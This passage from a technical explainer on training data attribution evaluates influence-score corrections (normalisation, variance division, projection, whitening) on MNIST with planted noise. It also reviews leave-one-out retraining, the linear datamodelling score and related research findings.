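The aim is to shrink directions that all queries share, such as those produced by a common prompt template. Using $R_{\text{query}}$ alone would strongly amplify directions that are rare among the queries, and with few queries the matrix may have no inverse. Chang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that the 1,000th largest singular values of the two terms are about equal, so the queries' matrix dominates in roughly the 1,000 strongest directions. This $\lambda$ depends on the size of the gradients, so there's no reason to copy their values of 0.90 or 0.99 to another dataset.

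Unit normalisation then scales each vector to length 1, and the dot product of the two vectors is the score. Normalisation removes the advantage of examples with large gradients, but it can create a new nuisance. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the sentences ranked among the ten most influential for factual queries were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

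### Two tests that need no retraining

Fuchs judged the scores with two proxy tests. In the same-digit test, he took a test image as the query and compared the scores of two training images, one of the same digit and one of another digit. The method succeeded if the same-digit image scored higher.

The label test scores one training image twice, once with its correct label and once with a deliberately wrong one. The method succeeds if the correctly labelled copy scores higher. The copies have identical pixels, so any difference between their scores must come from the label. The post's column heading suggests that the query shows the same digit as the training image, and the calculations below assume this.

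Each comparison has two candidates, so a random score wins 50% of the time. A win rate of 70% is therefore less impressive than it may look, because a method could reach it by ranking 40% of the pairs correctly and guessing on the other 60%.

Both tests check only whether scores agree with the digit classes, and neither measures the effect of removing an image and retraining. Checking agreement with classes can favour the wrong method, as it did in Koh and Liang's experiment with 1s and 7s.

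### The results

| Score | Clean, same digit | Clean, correct label | Noisy, same digit | Noisy, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | 96.8% | 100% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| Unit-normalised | 100% | 100% | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Divided by $\sqrt V$, normalised | 95.4% | 100% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| The same, two-sided projection | 71.9% | 72.7% | not run | not run |
| Two-sided, whitened | 64.1% | 65.4% | not run | not run |
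| Two-sided, whitened with mixed matrix | 76.1% | 76.0% | not run | not run |
| The same, one-sided projection | 86.9% | 89.2% | not run | not run |
| One-sided, whitened | 60.6% | 61.6% | not run | not run |
| One-sided, whitened with mixed matrix | 66.4% | 67.0% | not run | not run |

Both networks had learned to classify the digits, so a failure to train doesn't explain the drop from 96.8% to 69.2%. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ brought the same-digit rate on the noisy data back to 95.4%, the same as on the clean data.

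The division raised the same-digit rate by 22.6 points when there was planted noise to remove, but the clean column shows that it lowered the rate by 4.6 points when there was none. Fuchs attributes the drop to the division suppressing high-variance directions, which carry information about the class on clean digits.

### Why normalisation barely helped and the division did

The explanations in this part are inferences from the linear-layer formula, not findings of the post. In that formula, the score is the product of the output errors times the product of the inputs.

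In logistic regression, the label test measures only whether the sign of the input product is right. If the network again gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, the error product is 0.011 for the correctly labelled copy and −0.1 for the mislabelled one. If the input product is positive, the correct copy wins. If noise has made it negative, the wrong copy wins. Normalisation can't flip a sign, so it can't change the outcome of any comparison. Fuchs's rates of 69.6% before and 70.8% after normalisation fit this well. (An MLP adds up the scores of several layers, which leaves room for a small change.)

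A loss rate of 30.4% would mean that the noise flips the sign for about 30% of pairs. With an image product of 40, that would require a noise term with a standard deviation of 78. If Fuchs had appended 50 random inputs, each would have needed a standard deviation of about 3.3. The post doesn't give the number of inputs or their scale, so this is only a guess. But the same noise term would give a same-digit rate of about 71%, close to the 69.2% and 72.8% he measured, so flipped signs may explain both columns.

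Dividing by $\sqrt V$ cuts the noise term for 50 inputs to about 7. As expected from this reduction, both noisy rates returned to roughly their clean values.

On clean digits, normalisation helped for a different reason. Suppose the query is a 9 to which the network assigns some probability of being a 7, and one training image is a 4 that it confidently misclassifies as a 7. Both errors include too much probability on 7, so their product is positive. Because the misclassified 4 has a very large error, it can easily outscore a 9 that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence, whose error is tiny. Normalisation removes the advantage of having a large error, which could account for the rise from 96.8% to 100%.

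The loss of 4.6 points from the division is harder to explain, but rarely lit pixels are a plausible cause. A pixel that is fully lit in one of every 1,000 images has an average square of 0.001, so the division multiplies its contribution to the input product by 1,000. For a pixel fully lit in half the images, the factor is 2. Two 4s may then get a low score because they share no unusual pixels. The label test, whose rate stayed at 100%, would not show this problem because both copies of the image have the same pixels. Adding a small constant to $V$ would limit the amplification and so test this explanation.

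Some recent papers report TrackStar scores without this division, including one by Sindlinger and colleagues. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* leaves out the division because the optimiser's state was unavailable, and it also leaves out the mixed matrix. Whether these omissions matter depends on the nuisances in the data and model. Whitening alone may correct some of them, but a good result for the full formula may not hold without the division.

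### What projection and whitening cost

For the remaining steps, Fuchs kept the clean network and the division by $\sqrt V$. His MLP has two weight matrices and two sets of biases. The two-sided projection reduces each weight matrix to 8 × 8 numbers and each set of biases to eight, for a total of 144. As a control, he also used a one-sided projection, which flattens the whole gradient and projects it to 144 numbers. The same-digit rate fell from 95.4% to 71.9% with the two-sided projection and to 86.9% with the one-sided projection.

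A calculation for a single layer shows why the two-sided version loses more. It uses two images of the same digit that have the same error direction and whose inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.4. Each gradient is compressed to 64 numbers. With a one-sided projection, the score has the wrong sign in fewer than one in a thousand random draws. A two-sided 8 × 8 projection leaves only eight numbers for the inputs, and the sign is wrong in about one in eight draws.

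*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion more generally. For an acceptable error $\varepsilon$, its bound on the number of dimensions needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a one-sided projection and as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for a two-sided one. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as many dimensions in the first case and 16 times as many in the second.

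There is some evidence that compression also makes scores less accurate in language models. In their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and compared scores with 400 retrained models. EK-FAC without compression reached an LDS of 0.257, while TrackStar, compressed to 1,024 numbers per weight matrix, reached 0.184. They consider this gap consistent with the effect of compression, although the two methods also differ in how they approximate curvature.

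Whitening made Fuchs's results worse again, with same-digit rates of 64.1% and 60.6%. He suggests that the directions common to many MNIST gradients carry useful information about the digit. A rough calculation supports him. At the end of training, the average gradients of the ten digits cancel out, so they span at most nine directions. Suppose images of the same digit agree perfectly in those nine directions and are unrelated in the other 135. Whitening gives all 144 directions equal weight. The nine directions then raise the dot product of a same-digit pair by 10 relative to a different-digit pair, while the other 135 add a random difference with a standard deviation of about 16. The same-digit image therefore has the higher dot product only 73% of the time, despite the perfect agreement in the nine directions.

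If the calculation is right, a larger projection should make the whitened score worse on this test. With 1,000 dimensions, it gives 59%. Without whitening, a larger projection should improve the score by reducing random error. It would be easy to check whether the two curves move in opposite directions.

There are at least two other possible reasons for the drop. The first is the lack of damping, which the post doesn't mention. Hu and colleagues prove that without damping, a projection preserves influence scores exactly only if it has at least as many dimensions as the curvature matrix has independent directions. With 5,000 training images that can be up to 5,000, far more than 144. With damping $\lambda$, the requirement depends on the effective dimension instead,

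$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the curvatures in the separate directions. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the mixing weight.) Directions much steeper than $\lambda$ count almost fully and much flatter ones hardly at all, so $d_\lambda$ can be far below 5,000.

The second possible reason is a poor estimate of $R$. If the true strengths of all 144 directions were equal and Fuchs had estimated $R$ from 250 gradients, the weakest direction would appear about 17 times too weak, and whitening would amplify it far too much. Fuchs doesn't say in the post how many gradients went into $R$. The gradients are also computed with the true labels, so at the end of training a few misclassified images can dominate $R$. An image with an error of 0.95 contributes about 9,000 times as much as one with an error of 0.01.

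Mixing in the test images' gradients raised the two-sided rate from 64.1% to 76.1% and the one-sided rate from 60.6% to 66.4%. It isn't clear why, since mixing is supposed to suppress what the queries have in common, and the digit queries share no prompt template. If common directions are useful on MNIST, suppressing them more strongly should make the score worse. Perhaps the second matrix made the estimate of $R$ more stable, in which case any additional set of gradients would have helped.

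### How much weight the numbers can bear

Fuchs asks readers to take the example as "an intuition pump, not as evidence", and doesn't expect every pattern to hold with a different architecture, dataset or nuisance. He "vibe-coded" the example, meaning an AI wrote the code from his instructions. The post doesn't report the noise scale, number of pairs, random seeds or confidence intervals.

The first comparison appears to have used 250 pairs, because all its rates, for raw and normalised scores on clean and noisy data, are multiples of 0.4%. Later rates, such as 99.7% and 64.1%, are not, and would fit 1,000 pairs. If so, normalisation won 9 more same-digit comparisons out of 250 on the noisy data and 3 more label comparisons. Gains that small could be chance. With 250 pairs, the 95% margin of error for a rate of 72.8% would be about 5.5 points either way, so the rise to 95.4% is much too large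 to be chance.

Sampling pairs is only one source of chance. With one network for each kind of data, we can't tell how much the results would change with another random start. The projection is also random, and all pairs share the same draw, so adding pairs does not average out an unlucky one. This matters most when comparing the two projections. After whitening, the two-sided version was ahead by 3.5 points, which Fuchs reads as a sign that it combines better with whitening, but another draw might well reverse the order. Hu and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiments with five different projections for this reason.

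The bigger problem is that Fuchs dropped the noisy network before he tested projection and whitening. Even if he had kept it, whitening would have had little to correct, because dividing by $\sqrt V$ had already removed most of the planted noise. He tested whitening only on clean digits, which had no planted nuisance to remove, so the test could only measure its side effects. The table therefore doesn't show that whitening is harmful, since dividing by $\sqrt V$ also lowered the score on clean digits.

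A test with one nuisance feature also cannot show how the corrections rank in general. Unit normalisation did almost nothing for the noisy digits, but it brought the largest improvement in Chang and colleagues' tests on their language model, where long passages produced large gradients.

### The missing experiment

A full version would apply every step to three kinds of data: clean digits, digits with private noise and digits with a shared pattern. The private noise can be the 50 extra random inputs. A shared pattern spread over the whole image would test whitening better than a small bright patch, because dividing by $\sqrt V$ removes most of the patch's effect and leaves little for whitening to remove. For example, a patch of 25 pixels that adds 1,000 to every input product adds only 25 after the division. A fixed pattern of +1.13 and −1.13 over all 784 pixels also adds about 1,000, but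 it raises the typical size of every pixel by a similar amount, so the division can't selectively shrink it.

The two proxy tests would miss the shared pattern, because it disturbs the order of the images within a digit but not the sign of the score. The experiment needs a third measure that compares the scores with the clean twin's. For each query, the experimenter ranks the training images of the same digit by score under each network and calculates the rank correlation. The benchmark is the correlation between two clean networks with different seeds, since no method can be expected to agree better than that.

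The table gives the results that the reasoning so far predicts. All scores except the raw dot product end with unit normalisation.

| Score | Clean digits | Private noise | Shared pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product | Both win rates near 100% | Both fall towards 50% as the noise grows | Win rates near 100%, order within a digit disturbed |
| Normalised only | Near 100% | Almost no gain | Almost no gain |
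| Divided by $\sqrt V$ | Small loss on the same-digit test | Back to the clean level | Almost no gain |
| Whitened, no projection | Larger loss on the same-digit test | Same as whitened clean digits | Order recovers, same-digit rate falls |
| Projected, then whitened | Further loss from the projection | No recovery | Order partly recovers |
| Divided by $\sqrt V$, projected, whitened | Similar to the row above | Same as clean digits | Order partly recovers |
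| Full TrackStar, with mixed matrix | Depends on the second matrix | Same as clean digits | Better order if the second matrix captures the pattern |

Whitening without a projection is impossible for a large language model but feasible here, because the autocorrelation matrix of an MLP with 13,002 parameters has about 169 million entries and fits in memory. This row would show whether the loss in Fuchs's results comes from whitening itself or from combining it with a small projection.

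The fifth row tests the order of the steps. In logistic regression, 50 noisy inputs combined with nine independent error directions give 450 noisy directions in the gradient. When projected into 144 dimensions, they fill the whole space, so whitening has no separate set of directions to shrink. With only 5 noisy inputs there are 45 such directions, and whitening may be able to find them even after a one-sided projection. The shared pattern takes up only nine directions, so it should be correctable in either case. But those nine also separate the digits most clearly, so the same-digit rate should fall in the same cell where the order within a digit improves. If both measures improve, the explanation is wrong.

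Every cell should use the same pairs of images, five pairs of twin networks and several draws of the projection. About 2,000 comparisons per network would reduce the sampling error of a 70% win rate to 2 percentage points. The interval should also account for variation between networks and between projections, which is likely to be larger than this sampling error.

Hu and colleagues suggest first choosing the damping value that gives the best LDS on a validation set with a large projection. They then keep that value fixed and increase the number of dimensions to between 10 and 100 times $d_\lambda$, which was enough in their experiments. Their settings include an MLP on MNIST with 5,000 training and 500 test images, so the experiment could start from that setup.

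The mixed matrix needs its own controls. The experimenter can replace the queries' matrix with one from a second random sample of training images, or with additional damping. If either brings the same improvement, the benefit on MNIST does not come from what the queries share. The mixing weight also has to fit the smaller space. The Bergson library's documentation, *Trackstar*, gives a default of 1,000 directions to suppress, but the MNIST vectors have only 144. Suppressing the same proportion as in Chang and colleagues' experiments would mean suppressing about two directions.

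For a more direct test with the shared pattern, the experimenter could compute the second matrix from blank images that carry only the pattern, each labeled with a random digit. Chang and colleagues note that this matrix doesn't have to come from the queries, because any set of examples can define what should count less. Mixing it in should restore the order within each digit. If it doesn't, even with the exact nuisance supplied, there is little reason to expect the step to remove a prompt template when the matrix has to be computed from the queries.

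## Checking scores against retrained models

The win rates on MNIST show only whether scores agree with the digit classes. When training takes seconds, an experimenter can test the scores more directly by removing an example, retraining the model and comparing the resulting change with the example's score.

### Leave-one-out retraining

The simplest version removes one image at a time. The experimenter trains the model on all the data and records the loss on every query. They then set one training image's weight in the loss to zero, retrain from the same initial weights with the same batches, and record how much each query's loss rises. Setting the weight to zero instead of deleting the image keeps all other images in their original batches. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) removes images this way.

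Each retrained model gives one image's effect on all the queries. The experimenter repeats this for a few hundred images, then correlates the effects with the scores separately for each query. The images should include some with high, low and average scores, because a test that uses only top-ranked images can't find important ones that the method missed.

One image usually has a tiny effect, which makes it hard to measure. Suppose the image changes the query's loss by a fifth of the standard deviation between training runs. If the runs are independent, it takes 200 runs with the image and 200 without it to reduce the standard error of the estimated effect to half the effect.

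### The linear datamodelling score

Removing many images at once gives a larger effect to measure. For the LDS, the experimenter draws $K$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_K$ of the training data, all of the same size, and trains $R$ models on each with different random seeds $\xi_r$. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its images' scores. The measured value is the average output of its models, for example the log-probability of the query's correct digit:

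$$g_q(S_j)=\sum_{z\in S_j}s(z,z_q),\qquad \bar f_q(S_j)=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}f_q(S_j,\xi_r).$$

The LDS for the query is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of $K$ numbers,

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\bigl(\{g_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{K},\{\bar f_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{K}\bigr),$$

and the reported figure is usually the average over many queries.

For example, there might be six training images, *a* to *f*, with scores of 5, 3, 1, 0, −2 and −4, and five subsets of three images each.

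| Subset | Sum of scores | Measured log-probability | Rank by scores | Rank by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a, b, c* | 9 | −0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| *a, d, e* | 3 | −0.30 | 2 | 3 |
| *b, c, f* | 0 | −0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| *a, e, f* | −1 | −0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| *c, d, f* | −3 | −0.50 | 5 | 4 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS is $1-6\cdot4/(5\cdot24)=0.8$. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the LDS, because it depends only on rank order.

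Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, trained models on 100 subsets of a dataset of 1,617 small images of digits. Each subset contained half the images, and they trained 50 models on it with different seeds, for 5,000 models in total. At five seconds per model, that takes about seven hours. Leaving out each image in turn, with the same number of seeds, would take about 81,000 models and nearly five days.

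The subsets also give a stronger signal. If the effects of individual images add up, the outputs of models trained on random halves of the dataset vary by about $\sqrt n/2$ times the typical effect of one image, or about 20 times for $n = 1{,}617$ images.

LDS relies on the assumption that the effects of removing individual training examples add up. If two training images are near-duplicates, removing either one may barely change the model's output, while removing both changes it a lot. A method can therefore predict every leave-one-out effect correctly and still get a low LDS.

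### From a close match to a different question

Koh and Liang ran the leave-one-out check in 2017. They trained a logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, picked one misclassified test image, and retrained the model without each, in turn, of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence. Predicted and actual changes in the loss on the test image matched closely. They still matched when the inverse Hessian was estimated from fewer random samples than there were training images.

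They also ran the check on a convolutional network, using the 100 most influential images. For each image, they continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps without that image, rather than retraining from scratch. This made the check easier to pass, because the retrained network started in the region where the approximation should hold.

Basu, Pope and Feizi reported less encouraging results in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). According to Hong and colleagues, they found that influence estimates can disagree with leave-one-out retraining, and that the agreement depends on the network's depth, its regularisation and the choice of query. Nguyen and colleagues add that Basu's team linked the problem to the greater curvature of larger models and found that better estimates required strong regularisation. In 2023 Epifano and colleagues attributed part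 of the fragility to the design of the evaluation and argued that regularisation alone does not fix it.

Bae and colleagues had by then explained much of the disagreement. In 2022 they separated five sources of the gap between an influence estimate and retraining:

- **Warm start.** Retraining from scratch can end in a different solution from continuing with the trained parameters.
- **Proximity.** The damping term keeps the parameters close to where they were, which ordinary retraining does not.
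- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, continuing it changes the model even when no example is missing.
- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error.** The inverse is itself only approximate.

The first three change the question, while the last two are errors in answering it. Bae and colleagues proposed a reference that leaves out the first three, the proximal Bregman response. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters and $p_\theta(x_i)$ the model's predictions for training image $x_i$. The response to giving example $z_m$ extra weight $\epsilon$ is

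$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\bigl(p_{\theta^*}(x_i),p_\theta(x_i)\bigr)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2.$$

$D$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new predictions have moved from the old ones. For a classifier with the usual loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The last term penalises changes to the parameters.

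The other images' labels don't appear anywhere. With $\epsilon=0$ the minimum is therefore $\theta^*$ itself, even if training stopped early. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the average divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top G\,\Delta\theta$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Minimising the whole expression then gives

$$\Delta\theta=-\epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m),$$

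which is exactly the damped influence function.

To test the code on a small model, the experimenter can compute the proximal Bregman response by minimising the expression with $\epsilon=-1/n$, starting from the trained parameters. If the scores match the response but not the retrained models, the implementation is probably right and retraining measures a different quantity. If they match neither, the likely causes are a poor approximation of $G$, too few solver steps, or a bug.

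### Choosing the question before the reference

Li and colleagues turned this distinction into a general framework in September 2026. In their framework, defining an influence means specifying the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data and the process that turns this change into a new model.

They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST. They ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 queries, changing one choice at a time, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

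| What changed | Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and logit of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Change to the data | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Change to the data | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 |

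A logit is the raw output for a class before the model converts outputs to probabilities, and the hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The correct class's logit can rise without making that class more probable if the other logits also rise. With 20,000 training images, an extra weight of 0.1 on one image amounts to 2,000 additional copies of it.

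In the last row, a $\tau$ of 0.043 means that the two rankings put 52% of pairs in the same order, barely more than chance. The one-step values are exact, since Li and colleagues took the step and measured the result. The inverse-Hessian values are exact in a weaker sense, because they describe an infinitesimal change and the calculation included damping of 0.01. The damping is unlikely to have caused the disagreement, since it pulls the ranking towards that of the plain gradient product.

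Approximation error appeared even when the question was held fixed. The first-order estimate of a gradient step's effect became less accurate as the step grew, and the inverse-Hessian estimate became less accurate as the extra weight grew. For the logit, the first-order estimate stayed accurate at all step sizes, because the logit in logistic regression is a linear function of the parameters.

A small convolutional network gave similar results for the training process, but a strange one for the change to the data. Removing an image and giving it extra weight produced unrelated rankings, and after adjusting for the two changes being opposite, the signs agreed for only 5% to 11% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Non-convergence is a plausible explanation, because if the network was still improving when re-optimisation started, both changes would appear to lower most query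 losses, whichever image was involved. Anyone who retrains from a warm start should therefore also continue training on the full data for equally long and subtract the resulting change in loss.

The choice of behaviour affects how well influence scores find mislabelled data. Li and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and looked for the wrong labels with several methods. With TracIn, 54% of the top-ranked tenth were mislabelled when the scores used the loss on trusted images, and 83% when they used the logit. Removing that tenth and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.1 points with the loss and 3.2 with the logit. For LiSSA, an iterative approximation to the inverse Hessian, switching from the loss to the logit made detection worse in the top tenth, so neither behaviour works best for every method.

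Before retraining anything, it helps to write down the question and match the reference to it.

| Question | Reference | Methods closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| What would one more step on this example do? | Take the step and measure | Gradient similarity |
| How would this model shift if the example counted less and everything else stayed close? | Proximal Bregman response | Damped influence functions, EK-FAC |
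| How would this run have ended without the example? | Retrain with the same seed and data order | MAGIC |
| How would newly trained models differ on average? | Retrain with many seeds | Scores averaged over several models |

Someone who wants to clean a dataset before the next training run needs an answer to the last question. It is still fair to test gradient similarity against retrained models, as long as a poor result is treated as evidence against using the method for this purpose, not as evidence of a bug in the code.

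### How much of the effect is chance

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the leave-one-out effect is too noisy to serve as a reference. They trained a two-layer convolutional network on 150 MNIST images of three digits and tested it on 900 others, which gives 135,000 pairs of training and test images. For each pair, they used 50 models trained with the training image and 50 trained without it, taking each group of 50 from the last five checkpoints of ten runs. They then tested whether the average effect differed from zero.

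When each run started from different weights, the average p-value was 0.33, so chance could explain the effect for many pairs. When the initial weights were the same and only the batches were shuffled, it fell to 0.025, so initialisation was the larger source of noise for this network. For a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as a three-layer network, the p-value was 0.79 even with fixed initial weights.

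In one study, average scores from influence functions, the dot product of gradients and the cosine of gradients did not correlate with the average leave-one-out effect. All three methods did correlate with the effect of one additional training step. The cosine was also much more stable across runs, with an average p-value of 0.003, than the leave-one-out effect it was supposed to estimate, so a stable ranking is not evidence that the ranking is correct.

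Noise also limits the LDS. Let $V$ be the variance of the true average output between subsets and $\sigma^2$ the variance between runs on the same subset. Even perfect scores can then only reach a correlation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2/R}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 with one run per subset and 0.95 with ten. The experimenter can estimate the ceiling by training another $R$ models on each subset, correlating the two sets of averages, and taking the square root. An LDS of 0.4 is poor if the ceiling is 0.95 but respectable if the ceiling is 0.5.

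Averaging over seeds hides changes in spread, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues want to capture. They compare distributions by the change in mean, the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. In a regression with one input variable, removing the point with the largest Wasserstein distance hardly moved the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more. A different point shifted the average most. They also used their method to find MNIST images that would change the variance a lot but the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

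To predict such changes without retraining, they differentiate through the training run. Let $r_t$ be the sensitivity of the parameters after step $t$ to reducing the weight of example $z_k$. For a step of size $\eta$ on a batch of $B$ examples with Hessian $H_t$,

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta}{B}\,\delta_{k}^{t}\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta_t),$$

where $\delta_k^t$ is 1 if the batch contains the example and 0 otherwise. Each time the example comes up, it adds to the sensitivity, and the curvature then shrinks or amplifies what has accumulated. Repeating the calculation over several runs gives a predicted distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions emerge as a limit of this procedure, without the assumption that the loss is convex, and so call them "secretly distributional". This gives a reason to compare influence functions with averages over many runs, in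 spite of their weak match with single ones.

### Fixing the seed, and what it costs

MAGIC takes the opposite approach to randomness. It fixes the initial model weights and the order of the data, so the trained model depends only on how each training example is weighted. A single model retrained with the same seed and order is then a valid reference. However, even an exact derivative may fail to predict the effect of actually removing examples.

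In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) examined when influence estimation succeeds. They trained GPT-2-style language models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic, and traced the loss on arithmetic problems with an order of operations that was missing from the training data. To check the scores, they removed random sets of text blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint with the data in the same order, and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

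For the whole run of the smaller model, the method broke down. The running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting its size made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, not distinguishable from chance with 12 subsets. Over short windows that started from saved checkpoints, the scores did much better:

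| Training steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS, 86-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

The optimiser also affected the LDS, which was 0.84 with Muon, an alternative to Adam. Without a small damping constant in the optimiser, the scores were not finite, but a much larger constant prevented the model from learning arithmetic. Batch size and number of steps often changed together, so the experiments don't show which matters more. In the larger model, windows of 100 steps with 512 blocks each reached a median LDS of 0.86 to 0.99, with the lowest value when the model was just starting to solve the problems.

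An LDS from one training recipe therefore doesn't carry over to another, even for a method that computes the derivative exactly. The rankings don't carry over either. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, optimiser or damping but kept the same blocks, the correlation between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. When they changed the seed, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. So a near-perfect LDS on a fixed seed shows that the scores explain that run, but it is little help in deciding what to leave out of the next run.

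For an MLP on digits, it makes sense to compare the scores with both a model retrained from the same seed and the average over 50 seeds. If the scores predict the same-seed result but not the average, the method works, and the influence of individual images depends mostly on the random seed.

### Whether better curvature helps

Hong and colleagues found that a more accurate Hessian generally brings the scores closer to retrained models, which was not guaranteed because the damped formula approximates the proximal Bregman response. They trained small MLPs on 8 × 8 pixel images and compared the full Hessian with four increasingly crude substitutes. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix had the highest LDS, followed by a version that treats the layers separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

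The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total error in the matrix and to the total drop in LDS from the full Hessian to K-FAC. The network had eight layers with 16 units each.

| Simplification | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix for the Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Layers treated separately | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
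| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC for EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 epochs (passes through the data), replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused only 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the fall in LDS. The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the part of the curvature that comes from the network's non-linearity, and this part shrinks as the model fits its training data. For a briefly trained MLP, it is therefore worth computing the full Hessian before attributing a low LDS to the planted noise. The methods also differed less towards the end of training, so the percentages for 1,000 epochs are shares of a smaller fall in LDS.

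Hong and colleagues used no damping and instead ignored all directions with curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value. They did not vary this threshold. Since strong damping makes all these methods resemble the plain dot product, the gains could well be smaller with the usual damping.

Bayesian influence functions use the covariance between two examples' losses instead of the Hessian. The method estimates this covariance by continuing training with added noise, so that the parameters vary around their trained values. If the parameters follow a normal distribution around a minimum, the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence function. The remaining terms capture more complicated shapes of the loss.

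*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compares its method with EK-FAC on a ResNet-9, a small image classifier with two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Each comparison used 100 models retrained on random subsets of varying size, and the experiment was run five times. The Bayesian method had the higher LDS when the subsets were small. EK-FAC scored slightly higher when they were large, but the difference was within the margin of error. Small subsets differ more from the full dataset, so the higher-order terms may explain the Bayesian method's advantage, although the paper doesn't rule out errors in EK-FAC's approximation as the cause.

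This order may not be reliable. The LDS varied widely between the five repetitions, while the two methods' scores rose and fell together. The scored model had trained for eight epochs and the retrained ones for only one, so the reference also reflects a different training recipe. The paper also calculates the LDS differently, by ranking the queries within each subset instead of the subsets for each query. Some queries are hard for every model, so a method can do well on this version partly by detecting which queries are hard.

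The methods also ranked differently on a language model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. EK-FAC reached 0.22, the plain dot product 0.20 and the Bayesian method 0.11, even after a wide search for good settings. The standard deviations were 0.11 to 0.13, so EK-FAC's lead over the dot product is little evidence that it is the better method.

### Retraining with planted noise

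Comparing a method's LDS on the noisy network and its clean counterpart shows whether the method gets worse when noise is present. It doesn't show that the method confuses noise with influence. To test for this confusion, the experimenter has to remove groups of images chosen by their nuisance value and digit.

Groups are also more reproducible than single examples. From a checkpoint of the larger model, Lee and colleagues removed one type of arithmetic text at a time and trained for eight epochs. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 problems, compared with 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. Without isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", it solved 126. The order of the four arithmetic types matched their share among the most helpful blocks, even though the rankings of individual blocks did not survive a change of seed. (With only four types, this is suggestive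 at best, and the worked examples had the same format as the test problems.)

For the digits, one extra input is enough. Take 5,000 training images, 500 per digit, and give half the images of each digit the value +9 and the other half −9, at random. The input product of two images then rises by 81 if their signs match and falls by 81 if they don't. With an image product of 40 and the same error products as before, the plain dot product gives the following scores:

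| Training image, compared with the query | Score | Expected effect of removal on the query's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same digit, same sign | 1.34 | Rises |
| Same digit, opposite sign | −0.46 | Rises almost as much |
| Other digit, same sign | −0.15 | Little change |
| Other digit, opposite sign | 0.05 | Little change |

According to these scores, removing 4s with the opposite sign should help a query 4. If retraining shows that removing them hurts, the method has failed, whichever estimand is chosen.

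There are 20 combinations of digit and sign, with 250 images each. The experimenter removes 50 random images from one combination, retrains with 50 seeds, and repeats this for the other 19. As controls, the experimenter also trains with 50 seeds on the full dataset and on the dataset without each of four random groups of 50 images. This makes 1,250 models in total, which take less than two hours to train at five seconds each. All queries share the same retrained models, so the experimenter can reduce the noise further by averaging over test images with the same digit and sign.

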